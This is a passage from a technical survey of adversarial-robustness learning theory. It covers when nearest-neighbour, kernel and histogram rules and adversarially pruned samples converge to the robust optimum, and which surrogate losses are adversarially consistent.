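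Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently proposed nearly the same target, which they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. They developed a way to enlarge the training set instead of analysing existing rules. Their method adds copies of each training point, with the same label, at random positions within half the distance to the nearest oppositely labelled point. They proved that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule stays consistent for ordinary error on the enlarged sample when labels are deterministic, but they did not prove convergence under attack.

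### Why k must outgrow log n

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that k-nearest neighbours isn't neighbourhood consistent if k grows no faster than a multiple of log n. In their counterexample, x is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, so the Bayes classifier switches from negative to positive at 1/2.

Let k = c log n for some constant c. The Bayes classifier labels every input in the strip from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 − 3Δ/4 negative. The strip contains about Δn/4 training points, which we can divide from left to right into about Δn/(4k) blocks of k consecutive points. For essentially every block, some input in the strip has exactly that block as its k nearest neighbours. The rule predicts "positive" at that input if at least half of the block's labels are positive.

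Each label in the strip is positive with probability at least 1/2 − Δ. A standard lower bound for the binomial distribution says that a given block reaches half positives with probability at least

e^(−kD) / √(2k), where D = −(1/2) log(1 − 4Δ²).

For small Δ, D is about 2Δ². With k = c log n, the exponential term equals n^(−cD). Multiplying by the number of blocks shows that the expected number of blocks with a wrong vote is at least of order

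n^(1 − cD) / (log n)^(3/2).

This grows without limit if cD < 1, and for any c, a small enough Δ makes that true. The blocks are independent because they have separate labels, so the probability of at least one wrong vote tends to 1.

For example, with a million training points, c = 5 and Δ = 0.1, k is 69 and the strip from 0.4 to 0.425 holds about 362 blocks. At η = 0.4, a vote among 69 points is wrong roughly 4.5% of the time, so about 16 blocks are wrong. With k = 1,000, there are only 25 blocks, and the chance that any of them is wrong is negligible.

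Each wrong block mislabels only a small fraction of inputs, and the ordinary error still converges to the Bayes risk, but the effect under attack is much larger. With κ = 1/2, the region around every x from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 − 7Δ/8 covers the whole strip. If the rule predicts "positive" even once in the strip, it can't be correct throughout the region around any of these inputs when the label is negative. It very probably predicts "negative" elsewhere in the strip, so it fails on the positive labels as well. These inputs have probability Δ/8, and the Bayes classifier is right on more than half of them, so the shortfall is at least Δ/16 and doesn't shrink as n grows.

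The argument also applies to an adversary with a fixed radius r. Such an adversary succeeds against the Bayes classifier only on inputs within r of 1/2, apart from inputs whose labels are already wrong. If Δ is at most 2r, one wrong vote in the strip lets the adversary succeed on inputs to the left of 1/2 up to a distance of r + 3Δ/4 from it.

### Why faster growth is enough

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also proved the converse. If k/log n tends to infinity and k/n tends to zero, k-nearest neighbours is neighbourhood consistent.

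The main step is a count. There are infinitely many places where an adversary might move an input, but they produce only finitely many sets of k neighbours. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri bound the number by a multiple of n^(d+3). The positions of the training inputs determine these sets, so the labels within each set are still independent. If every point in a set has η of at least 1/2 + Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong majority to e^(−2kΔ²). The probability that any such set has a wrong majority is then at most of order

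n^(d+3) e^(−2kΔ²).

For every fixed Δ > 0, this tends to zero when k grows faster than log n. Requiring k/n to tend to zero keeps the neighbours local, so a point near the positive region doesn't draw its votes from the negative one.

If η stayed at least some fixed distance from 1/2, a large enough multiple of log n would also suffice. No multiple suffices when η(x) = x, because η comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 and some inputs are always too uncertain. The threshold therefore comes from requiring convergence on all distributions with continuous η, including those where the boundary passes through noisy data. It is also far below the √(dn log n) of Wang and colleagues.

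### Kernel rules and histograms

A kernel rule lets every training point vote, with a weight K(u/h) that depends on its distance u from the input. The bandwidth h sets the scale on which the weight falls. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved neighbourhood consistency for kernel rules under four conditions:

- K is decreasing and has a finite integral over the input space.
- h tends to 0 while nh^d tends to infinity.
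- K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 as u grows, for every c > 1.
- (n/log n) K(u/h) tends to infinity with n, for every distance u ≥ 0.

The first two conditions are enough for ordinary consistency. The third ensures that, far from the data, the nearest training points outweigh all the others. Exponential and Gaussian kernels satisfy it, but K(u) = 1/(1 + u²) does not. With that kernel and a small h, weights fall roughly as the inverse square of the distance. Suppose 30% of the data are positives at distance 1 from some point, and 70% are negatives at distance 1.2. The total weight is then proportional to 0.30 for the positives and to 0.70/1.44, or about 0.49, for the negatives. The rule predicts "negative" although the positives are closer, and more data won't change the outcome. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's simulation with this kernel shows the same kind of failure.

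The fourth condition prevents the bandwidth h from shrinking too quickly. It requires h log n to tend to infinity for the exponential kernel K(u) = e^(−u), and h√(log n) to tend to infinity for the Gaussian kernel K(u) = e^(−u²). Both requirements are severe. At a million points, 1/√(log n) is 0.27, whereas n^(−1/3), a bandwidth that is acceptable for ordinary consistency in one or two dimensions, is 0.01. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because the proof bounds the influence of a single training point by very pessimistically treating all the others as if they lay at the greatest possible distance. The proof also assumes that all the inputs and their robustness regions fit into a bounded set.

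Histogram rules fail for a different reason. They repeatedly split the input space into smaller cells until no cell contains more than a set number of training points, then take a majority vote in each cell. A cell without training points gets a default label, which is negative in Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's version. Ordinary test inputs fall into these empty cells less often as the sample grows, but an adversary can move an input into one.

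Suppose all inputs, including attacked ones, lie between 0 and 1. Positives are uniform from 0 to 1/3 and negatives are uniform from 2/3 to 1, with equal total probability. As n grows, the rule keeps halving its cells, which creates empty cells to the right of 1/3 and ever closer to it. The rule labels these cells negative by default. With κ = 1/2, the region around every positive input above 1/6 extends past 1/3 into these cells. The rule's ordinary error tends to zero, but half of the positives remain vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour rule avoids this because it has no default label and classifies a point just beyond 1/3 by the votes of the positives nearest to it.

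### When the Bayes classifier is the wrong target

All of these convergence theorems compare the learned rule with a classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier. Whether the rule also approaches R\*(r) depends on how much probability lies near the Bayes decision boundary.

Chowdhury and Urner show that if inputs within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary have total probability at most ε, its adversarial risk is at most R\*(0) + ε, because an attack can change its prediction only on those inputs. Since R\*(0) is at most R\*(r), the Bayes classifier is within ε of the robust optimum. A nearest-neighbour rule that becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier gets equally close to that optimum.

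The condition isn't necessary. In the earlier example of two normal classes, a lot of probability lies within r = 1 of the Bayes boundary at 0, but that boundary still has the lowest adversarial risk because the classes are symmetric. The nearest-neighbour rule with a suitably growing k therefore converges to the robust optimum there.

These rules do not converge to the robust Bayes-optimal classifier on some other distributions. Chowdhury and Urner consider two equally likely inputs less than r apart, one always negative and the other always positive. A learner that is consistent for ordinary error must eventually label both correctly, which gives it an adversarial risk of 1. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/2, the lowest possible, but its ordinary error is also 1/2, so no learner can be consistent for both kinds of error on this distribution.

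On the island distribution, a nearest-neighbour rule that converges to the Bayes classifier labels the island negative at every radius r, which is robustly optimal only up to r = 0.025. At larger radii, more data only helps the rule locate the island more precisely. To reach the optimum, it would have to discard the island's negatives before voting, which pruning the sample to a chosen radius can do.

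## Pruning the sample to reach the robust optimum

Adversarial pruning removes training points until any two with opposite labels are more than 2r apart, then trains the same learning rule on the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri first analyze distributions that need no pruning.

### Classes more than 2r apart

A distribution is r-separated if every positive input is more than 2r from every negative input. Every input then has a definite label, and some classifier has astuteness 1 at radius r. The question is which learning rules approach that value.

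Nearest-neighbour, kernel and histogram rules are all weighted votes. At an input x, the i-th training point gets a nonnegative weight w_i(x), and the weights add up to 1. The rule predicts "positive" if the positive training points have more than half of the weight. The weights may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels.

Stone's 1977 theorem gives three conditions under which a weighted vote is consistent for ordinary error. They concern the weights at a random test input X:

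1. For some constant c and every non-negative function g with a finite mean, the expected weighted average of g over the training inputs is at most c times the mean of g(X).
2. For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight of the training points more than a away from X tends to 0.
3. The expected value of the largest single weight tends to 0.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri point out that the second condition, locality, is enough for ordinary consistency on separated data. For consistency under attack they strengthen it. For all distances 0 < a < b, the expected value of

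the largest total weight, over all x′ within a of X, of the training points more than b from x′

must tend to 0. Stone's version looks only at X itself, whereas this one covers every point that an adversary of radius a can reach. The distance b has to exceed a because the adversary may move X to a place where the nearest data are a distance a away.

To see why this is sufficient, take a positive input x and an adversary who moves it by at most r − γ, where γ is the slack in the definition of r-consistency. Every negative training point is more than 2r from x, so it is more than r + γ from the new position x′. The strengthened condition, with a = r − γ and b = r, makes the total weight of these points negligible at all such x′ simultaneously. The positive points therefore outweigh the negative ones at every x′, and the astuteness at radius r − γ tends to 1. If the gap between the classes exceeds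 2r by some fixed amount, the same argument at a slightly larger radius shows that the astuteness at r itself tends to 1.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule meets the condition whenever k/n tends to 0. The proof covers almost all of the probability with finitely many small balls. Each ball has positive probability, so it contains more than k training points when the sample is large. If X starts in one of these balls and an adversary moves it by a distance a, at least k training points are still within a distance only slightly greater than a, so all k nearest neighbours lie within b. Even k = 1 works, because there are no noisy labels to average out.

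A kernel rule meets the condition if its bandwidth h tends to 0 and, for every c > 1, K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 as u grows. With the Gaussian kernel e^(−u²) and h = 0.1, a training point at distance 0.2 has about 5% of the weight of one at distance 0.1. At h = 0.05, it has about six millionths of the weight. Unlike the kernel theorem for noisy labels, this theorem does not limit how fast h may shrink.

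Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also give an example to show that some condition on the kernel is necessary, but the printed version doesn't work. Negatives are at −1 with probability 0.1, positives are at 1 with probability 0.9, and the kernel is e^(−min(u, 0.2)²). The paper describes the resulting rule as consistent for ordinary error, but this kernel never falls below 96% of its value at 0, so the positives outvote the negatives even at −1.

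The example works with the slowly decaying kernel 1/(1 + u²). As h shrinks, the rule labels −1 correctly, but it labels points more than 0.5 to the right of −1 as positive, because the positives are nine times as numerous as the negatives and less than three times as far away. For any r between 0.5 and 1, the astuteness therefore tends to 0.9, although 1 is attainable.

### A histogram that stays at 0.8

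Histogram rules, which label empty cells negative by default, can fail even on separated data. In Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example, positives are uniform between 0 and 1/4, negatives are uniform between 1/2 and 1, and r = 0.1. The classes are 0.25 apart, which is more than 2r = 0.2.

With enough data, the rule halves the interval from 0 to 1 and then halves its left half. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains a training point, so the rule never splits it and always labels it negative. An adversary can move any positive input above 0.15 into this cell. Those inputs make up 0.1/0.25 = 40% of the positives. If the classes are equally likely, as the paper's figures imply, that is 20% of all inputs, so the astuteness stays at 0.8 for every large n.

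The ordinary error still tends to 0. Pruning can't help here because the data are already separated and it would remove nothing.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule puts its boundary halfway between the rightmost positive and the leftmost negative in the sample. The rule's astuteness is exactly 1 if that boundary lies between 0.35 and 0.4. The boundary is certain to lie there if the sample contains a positive point above 0.2 and a negative point below 0.55, and a sample of 100 points contains both with probability above 99%.

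### Pruning as a matching problem

When the classes overlap, there may be no classifier with astuteness 1. Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning for this case. Given r, the method keeps a largest subset of the training sample in which points with opposite labels are more than 2r apart, and trains an ordinary rule on that subset. Unlike the robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule, it doesn't have to keep confidently labelled points, so it can discard all the sample points in a region that the Bayes classifier gets right.

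The method solves the same problem that defines the robust Bayes-optimal classifier, with the sample in place of the distribution. Two points with opposite labels conflict if they are at most 2r apart, because no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius r on the two points. The share of points that pruning keeps is therefore the highest astuteness any classifier can have on the sample.

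Take six points from the island distribution, where the label is negative between 0.4 and 0.5 and positive elsewhere, and let r = 0.03. The positives are at 0.37, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.53, and the negatives are at 0.42 and 0.48. Opposite labels conflict if they are at most 0.06 apart, which gives four conflicts:

| Negative | Conflicting positives |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.37 and 0.39 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 and 0.53 |

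Removing the two negatives resolves all four conflicts. One removal isn't enough, because the conflicting pairs (0.42, 0.39) and (0.48, 0.52) share no point, so each requires its own removal. With two labels, the König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that the minimum number of removals equals the maximum number of conflicting pairs that share no point. An algorithm that finds the largest set of such pairs, called a maximum matching, also yields the best pruned subset.

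The same thing happens in a large sample from this distribution. To keep any set of negatives, pruning must remove all the positives within 0.06 of them, and those positives outnumber the kept negatives by at least 2% of the sample, up to random fluctuation. So pruning very probably removes every negative. A nearest-neighbour rule trained on the remaining points labels every point positive, which is the robust optimum at this radius.

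Yang and colleagues use the Hopcroft–Karp matching algorithm, which takes time of order m√n for n points and m conflicting pairs. For sparse data and a small r, m is roughly proportional to n, so the running time is of order n^1.5. But at a fixed radius with overlapping classes, m grows like n² and the running time grows like n^2.5. On the island distribution at r = 0.03, m is about 0.0036n², which is 360,000 pairs for 10,000 points and 3.6 billion for a million.

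### The consistency theorem

Yang and colleagues argued informally that a rule trained on the pruned sample should approximate the robust optimum. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved this with some slack in the radius. After pruning, k-nearest neighbours is r-consistent if k/n tends to 0, and a kernel rule is r-consistent under the same two kernel conditions as before. The theorem holds for every distribution and allows k = 1 even when labels are noisy, because pruning leaves no points with opposite labels close together.

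The proof first shows that the pruned subset is large. By the law of large numbers, a fixed robust Bayes-optimal classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius r around about a fraction A\*(r) of the training points. Those points contain no conflicts, so the largest conflict-free subset is at least as big.

Next, the trained classifier has to be robust at the points that pruning kept. For k = 1, if the adversary moves a kept point by at most r, it stays within r of its original position and more than r from every kept point with the opposite label, so its nearest neighbor still has the same label. For larger k and for kernel classifiers, the locality condition gives the same robustness at nearly all kept points, out to a radius of r − γ.

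The remaining step is to extend the result from training points to new inputs. Good performance on the training sample proves little by itself, because the classifier was built from that sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri divide most of the input space into finitely many small regions before the sample is drawn. If the classifier protects one training point in a region out to some radius, it protects the entire region out to that radius minus the region's diameter. The classifier's astuteness then depends only on which regions contain kept positives and which contain kept negatives. There are finitely many such patterns, so for large n the sample frequencies are close to the true probabilities for all of them at once.

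The slack enters in this last step. Smaller regions cost less radius, but there are more of them.

The paper states the theorem for any totally bounded metric space, which is slightly too general. The claim that no classifier can protect both points of a conflicting pair holds only if some point lies within r of both. If the space consisted of two points 1.5r apart, the adversary could not change either one and A\*(r) could be 1, yet pruning would discard one class. The problem doesn't arise for vectors in a box, because the midpoint of any two inputs is also a possible input.

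### How large the sample must be

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give no rate of convergence, but for k = 1 their argument yields an explicit sample size. Let the inputs be vectors of d numbers between 0 and 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Cubes of side γ divide this space into s = ⌈1/γ⌉^d cells. Each cell contains kept positives, kept negatives or neither, which makes at most 3^s patterns. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them shows that

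n ≥ 2(s log 3 + log(2/δ)) / ε²

is enough for an astuteness of at least A\*(r) − ε at radius r − γ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This sample size is the same for every distribution on the cube. No such sample size exists for ordinary error, but one exists here because the slack means the classifier does not have to resolve any detail finer than γ. As γ shrinks to 0, s and the bound on n grow without limit.

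With ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 12,000 training points in one dimension, 91,000 in two and nearly 9 trillion in ten. The confidence level matters far less than the dimension, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 3,100 points in any dimension.

Separated classes need fewer points, but the number still grows exponentially with d. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) proved that if some classifier has astuteness 1 at radius r in the same distance, 37⌈1/r⌉^d training points give the 1-nearest-neighbour rule an average astuteness of at least 99% at radius r/2. A training point within r of a test input protects it at radius r/2. With n training points and s = ⌈1/r⌉^d cells of side r, the expected total probability of the cells that contain no training point is at most s/(en), which falls below 1% at n = 37s.

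Prach and Lampert also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on all separated distributions. In their construction, every coordinate except the last is a random sign, +1 or −1, and an arbitrary function of these signs determines the label. The last coordinate is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A linear classifier can predict the label from this coordinate without error, but an adversary can set the coordinate to 0. A robust classifier must therefore compute the arbitrary function, and the training data gives no information about its value on combinations of signs that don't appear there. With 27 coordinates, a million training points cover at most 1 in 67 of the combinations, so the learned classifier's astuteness, averaged over all such functions, is below 51%. A classifier that computes the function correctly has astuteness 1 at any radius below 1.

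These numbers limit what we can infer from separation in real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured four standard image collections and found that, except for a few noisy or duplicate images, different classes are more than twice the usual attack radius apart. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, removing three of 73,257 images leaves a minimum distance of 0.094 between classes, against an attack radius of 0.031. Pruning at that radius would remove almost no images. But a finite sample in a space with thousands of dimensions can be separated even when the distribution isn't, because randomly scattered points in such a space also lie far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to an image from one of them than to any other image of its own class. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule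 then misclassifies it even without an attack.

### At exactly radius r

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2020 theorem as proof that nearest-neighbour and kernel rules can achieve robust consistency after pruning, without mentioning the slack, which can't be dropped for k = 1. In one example, inputs lie in the plane with Euclidean distance. Positives have probability 0.6 and lie on a vertical line segment, and negatives have probability 0.4 and lie on a parallel segment exactly 2r to the left. Heights in both classes are uniform between 0 and 1.

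As with two classes at single points exactly 2r apart, the best choice is to answer "positive" everywhere, which gives A\*(r) = 0.6.

In a random sample, no two points have exactly the same height, so points with opposite labels are always more than 2r apart and pruning removes nothing. Suppose the adversary moves a test input horizontally to the point midway between the segments. The nearest training point is then the one closest in height, on either segment, and its label is positive with probability 0.6 regardless of the test label. The two labels agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The expected astuteness at radius r is therefore at most 0.52 for every n, so it cannot approach 0.6. At any smaller radius, it tends to 1 as n grows.

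On this distribution, letting k grow faster than log n solves the problem, because the 60% majority then wins at every midpoint. The 2020 theorem doesn't settle whether some choice of k works at exactly r for every distribution.

### More than two labels

The theorem covers two labels, though the argument for k = 1 carries over to any fixed number of labels. Computing the pruned subset is harder with three or more labels, because the conflicts no longer form a bipartite graph and the subset can't be found through matching in the same way.

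*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) proves that the problem is then NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for it. The proof starts from the problem of finding the fewest nodes whose removal breaks every link in a network, which is NP-hard even when every node has exactly three links. Each node becomes a vector with one coordinate per link, equal to 1 for the node's own links and 0 for the rest. The vectors of linked nodes share a 1 and are at Euclidean distance 2, while those of unlinked nodes are at distance √6 ≈ 2.45. If 2r lies between these distances, pruning the vectors solves the network problem.

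A fast approximation repeatedly picks a conflicting pair and removes both points until no conflicts remain. It removes at most twice as many points as necessary. In the six-point example, it could remove 0.39, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.52, although removing two points would be enough. Yang and colleagues note that the remaining points are still separated, so the trained rule remains robust. But the approximation may remove too much of the sample for the rule to reach A\*(r), and the consistency theorem doesn't cover it.

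With three labels, even exact pruning may lead to the wrong optimum if classifiers can randomise. Suppose three equally likely inputs with different labels form a triangle with sides of 1.9r. Each pair conflicts, so pruning keeps one point, and any deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 2/3. But no point is within r of all three inputs, so a classifier that picks at random between the two labels within reach has a risk of 1/2. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes this randomised optimum for a finite dataset by linear programming, with one constraint for each group of differently labelled inputs that an adversary can bring to a common point. With two labels, randomising doesn't lower the optimal risk.

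## Loss functions in adversarial training

Pruning directly minimises the number of errors on the sample. This is computationally intractable for linear rules and neural networks, so people train them on a surrogate loss.

The model gives each input x a score f(x), and the classifier answers "positive" if f(x) > 0 and "negative" otherwise. If we write the labels as y = +1 and y = −1, the product y·f(x) is positive when the score has the right sign, and large when the score is also far from 0. A surrogate loss φ turns this product into a cost. Three common choices are:

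- the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α)
- the logistic loss, φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α))
- the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for α ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at α = ρ, and stays at 0 from there on.

The hinge and logistic losses are convex (a line segment between any two points on the graph never falls below the graph), but the ρ-margin loss is not. All three are continuous, never increase with α, and tend to 0 as α grows. The results below assume these three properties.

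### Why a convex loss is enough without an adversary

Without an adversary, the score at one input has no effect on the loss at another, so we can look at a single input. If its label is positive with probability η, a score of α there costs on average

C(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

Let C\*(η) be the minimal conditional risk, the lowest value of C(η, α) over all scores α. Suppose η > 1/2, so that "positive" is the better answer, but the score is zero or negative. For a convex loss,

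C(η, α) ≥ φ((2η − 1)α) ≥ φ(0).

The first inequality is the definition of convexity, and the second holds because φ never increases and (2η − 1)α is at most 0. For small positive α, the expected loss C(η, α) is less than φ(0), because its slope at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative if φ′(0) is. Every score with the wrong sign therefore has an expected loss at least φ(0) − C\*(η) higher than that of the best score.

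For the logistic loss at η = 0.9, the best score is log 9 ≈ 2.2, which has an expected loss of 0.325, while any wrong answer has an expected loss of at least 0.693. As the average loss approaches its minimum, wrong answers at such inputs must become rare. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent for ordinary error if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a test that also covers non-convex losses. The test requires the minimum expected loss, C\*(η), to be below φ(0) for every η other than 1/2.

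The exception at η = 1/2 is harmless here because either label is wrong half the time, so the sign of the score doesn't matter. At that point, a convex loss reaches its minimum at a score of 0, and tiny positive and negative scores are almost equally good.

### Training on the worst nearby point

The adversarial surrogate risk is

R_φ(f, r) = the expected value of the largest φ(y·f(x′)) over all x′ within r of x.

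Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training sample, of the largest loss within each example's ball. To isolate the effect of the loss, the theory assumes that the score function f can be any function and that the distribution is known. Since the loss φ is non-increasing, the largest loss for a positive example is φ of the lowest score within its ball, and for a negative example it is φ of minus the highest score.

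*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) proves that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a counterexample, adapted from that work, that we can check by hand.

### A ball on which every convex loss fails

Let the two classes be equally likely and both uniform on the same ball of radius r around the origin. Then η = 1/2 at every input.

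The lowest possible adversarial risk is 1/2, because every classifier is wrong on half of the unperturbed inputs and an attack can only add errors. The classifier that always predicts negative achieves this minimum, since no attack can change its prediction.

When both labels are equally likely at every x, the lowest adversarial surrogate risk of a convex loss φ is φ(0). The worst loss near x is at least the loss at x itself, whose expected value over the two labels is C(1/2, f(x)). By convexity, C(1/2, f(x)) is at least φ(0), and a score of 0 everywhere attains this bound.

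Now take the score

f_m(x) = +1/m at the centre and −1/m everywhere else.

Every input in the ball lies within r of both the centre and other points. If an example is positive, the adversary can present a point with score −1/m, so the classifier outputs "negative" and the loss is φ(−1/m). If an example is negative, the adversary can present the centre, where the score is +1/m, so the classifier outputs "positive" and the loss is again φ(−1/m).

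The adversarial surrogate risk of f_m is therefore φ(−1/m), which tends to the minimum, φ(0), as m grows. But the adversarial risk of f_m is 1 for every m, which means the classifier gets every attacked example wrong. With the logistic loss and m = 100, the surrogate risk is 0.698, and the minimum is 0.693.

Every step of the argument still holds if we replace the jump at the isolated central point with a narrow continuous peak that falls from +1/m at the centre to −1/m a short distance away. The argument depends on both signs occurring within reach of every input, at scores so small that they barely affect the loss.

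The failure also doesn't show up in the exact minimisers. The logistic loss has just one here, a score of 0 throughout, and thresholding it gives "negative everywhere", which is optimal. But training produces a sequence of scores whose loss approaches the minimum without reaching it. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) compared exact minimisers to argue that every loss that is consistent for ordinary error is also adversarially consistent whenever each class has a density. The uniform ball is a counterexample because it has a density, and their 2023 paper explains why comparing minimisers isn't sufficient.

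### Which losses work for every distribution

The 2023 paper also gives a complete answer. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when

C\*(1/2) < φ(0).

The condition requires some score to have a lower average loss than a score of 0 when both labels are equally likely. A convex loss can't meet it, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The table also includes two versions of the sigmoid loss.

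| Loss | φ(0) | C\*(1/2) | Consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^α) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(α − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The sigmoid loss fails although it isn't convex. The values φ(α) and φ(−α) always add up to 1, so at η = 1/2 every score has the same expected loss, even those near 0. Shifting the curve to the right gives a score of 0 a higher expected loss than a large score of either sign. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses would work, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed it.

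The uniform ball example shows that the condition is necessary, since the calculation used only C\*(1/2) = φ(0). To prove that it is sufficient, Frank and Niles-Weed consider an optimal attack against the surrogate loss and the distribution of the data after that attack. If a sequence of scores drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum, then in the limit the scores minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data, and no other attack would raise the surrogate loss noticeably further. For the adversarial risk to be optimal too, both properties must also hold with the count of errors in place of the surrogate loss.

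The part about attacked data still holds, because a loss that meets the condition is also consistent without an adversary. Convex losses fail the part about other attacks, because moving an input from a score of 0.001 to a score of −0.001 barely changes the loss but flips the label. If C\*(1/2) < φ(0), this can't happen often. For some c > 0, any score between −c and c has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever η is. Scores in this range therefore become rare on the attacked data as the risk approaches its minimum.

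For the ρ-margin loss there is a shorter route. The loss is never less than the count of errors, so the adversarial surrogate risk of any f is at least R(f, r). Taking a robust Bayes-optimal classifier and scoring its two regions ρ and −ρ gives a loss of exactly 0 or 1 at every point, and hence a surrogate risk of R\*(r). The two minima are therefore equal, and

R(f, r) − R\*(r) ≤ R_φ(f, r) − R\*_φ(r),

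where R\*_φ(r) is the lowest adversarial surrogate risk. If training gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible ρ-margin risk on the distribution, the classifier is within one percentage point of the robust optimum. On the uniform ball, f_m has a ρ-margin risk of 1 while a constant score of ρ has 1/2, so the loss exposes the bad sequence immediately.

### When a convex loss works anyway

A loss that fails for some distributions may still work for a particular one. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank proved that when the inputs have a density, convex losses such as the hinge and the logistic are adversarially consistent for a distribution exactly when the distribution's robust Bayes-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The same holds for the plain sigmoid and other losses with C\*(1/2) = φ(0) that are consistent for ordinary error.

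The uniform ball fits this result. "Positive everywhere" and "negative everywhere" are both optimal there, but mixing the two gives a risk of 1. When the optimum is unique up to degeneracy, some optimal attack leaves no ties between the classes. Scores near 0 are then no longer near-optimal for a convex loss, so the argument from the previous theorem applies. When the optimum is not unique in this sense, a training sequence can fill a tied region with tiny scores whose signs classify poorly.

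The island distribution, where labels are negative from 0.4 to 0.5, illustrates both cases. At r = 0.01, let the score be 1 below 0.39, 0 from 0.39 to 0.41, −1 from 0.41 to 0.49, 0 from 0.49 to 0.51, and 1 above 0.51. At the left end, positives from 0.38 to 0.40 and negatives from 0.40 to 0.42 each have an adversarial hinge loss of 1, which contributes 0.04 to the risk. The right end contributes the same amount, so the total risk is 0.08. No score has a lower risk, because the minimum adversarial hinge risk is always 2R\*(r), and R\*(0.01) is 0.04.

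If we replace the zeros with very fine stripes of +1/m and −1/m, the hinge risk becomes 0.08(1 + 1/m), which still tends to the minimum. But the adversary can now cause almost every example in those strips to be misclassified, so the adversarial risk is about 0.08, twice the optimum.

At r = 0.03, minimizing the hinge loss does lead to the optimum, which erases the island. If the score is 1 everywhere, any change that lowers the loss on some of the negatives raises it on every positive within 0.06 of them. As with pruning, those positives outnumber the negatives by at least 2% of all inputs. Lowering the scores around the negatives by one unit therefore raises the hinge risk by at least 0.02, so a sequence that approaches the minimum must eventually stop doing so.

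### How common the failure is

Frank's theorem turns the known results about uniqueness into a list of where convex losses fail:

| Distribution | Attack radii at which convex losses fail |
|---|---|
| Classes more than 2r apart | none |
| Two equally likely normal classes, same mean, different variances | none |
| Two equally likely normal classes, same variance, different means | r at least half the distance between the means |
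| Island distribution | 0 < r ≤ 0.025 |
| x uniform on [−1, 1], η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0 | every r > 0 |

For separated classes, the result doesn't require a density, and Meunier and colleagues had already proved it for distributions whose lowest adversarial risk is 0. For two normal classes with equal variances, a convex loss fails only when the adversary can make the classes coincide. The loss can then lead to a classifier that is worse than a constant one.

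*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* describes distributions like the uniform ball as atypical. That seems right for exact failures, since a slight difference in density across the boundary breaks the tie in both the island and jump examples. But no known general conditions guarantee uniqueness for well-behaved distributions, even at small radii.

Near-ties are a more practical worry. Suppose the positives on the island distribution are 1% denser than the negatives, and r = 0.01. The best boundary at the left end is then at 0.41, which misclassifies only the negatives from 0.40 to 0.42 under attack, so the lowest hinge risk from that end is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The striped score has a hinge risk of 0.0202 + 0.02 = 0.0402, ignoring 1/m. This is only 0.0002 above the minimum, but its adversarial error at that end is about 0.04, which is 0.02 too high. Convex losses are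 consistent for this distribution, but the surrogate risk must be within 0.0002 of its minimum to rule out the stripes.

### Bounds on the error in terms of the loss

Surrogate risk bounds measure this effect by limiting how far the adversarial risk can exceed R\*(r), given how far the adversarial surrogate risk exceeds its minimum.

The easiest case is a distribution with R\*(r) = 0. If the adversary can make the classifier wrong at x, some score in the ball around x has the wrong sign or is 0, so the worst loss there is at least φ(0). Averaging over examples gives

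R(f, r) ≤ R_φ(f, r) / φ(0).

For the logistic loss, an adversarial loss of 0.05 on the distribution guarantees an adversarial error of at most 7.2%. This bound holds for every distribution, so a loss close to 0 always implies a robust classifier. Consistency becomes a problem only when the adversary makes some error unavoidable, which keeps the loss from approaching 0.

When R\*(r) is positive, the bound depends on how clearly one label dominates after an optimal attack. Suppose the probability of a positive label on the attacked data always differs from 1/2 by at least a. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves that

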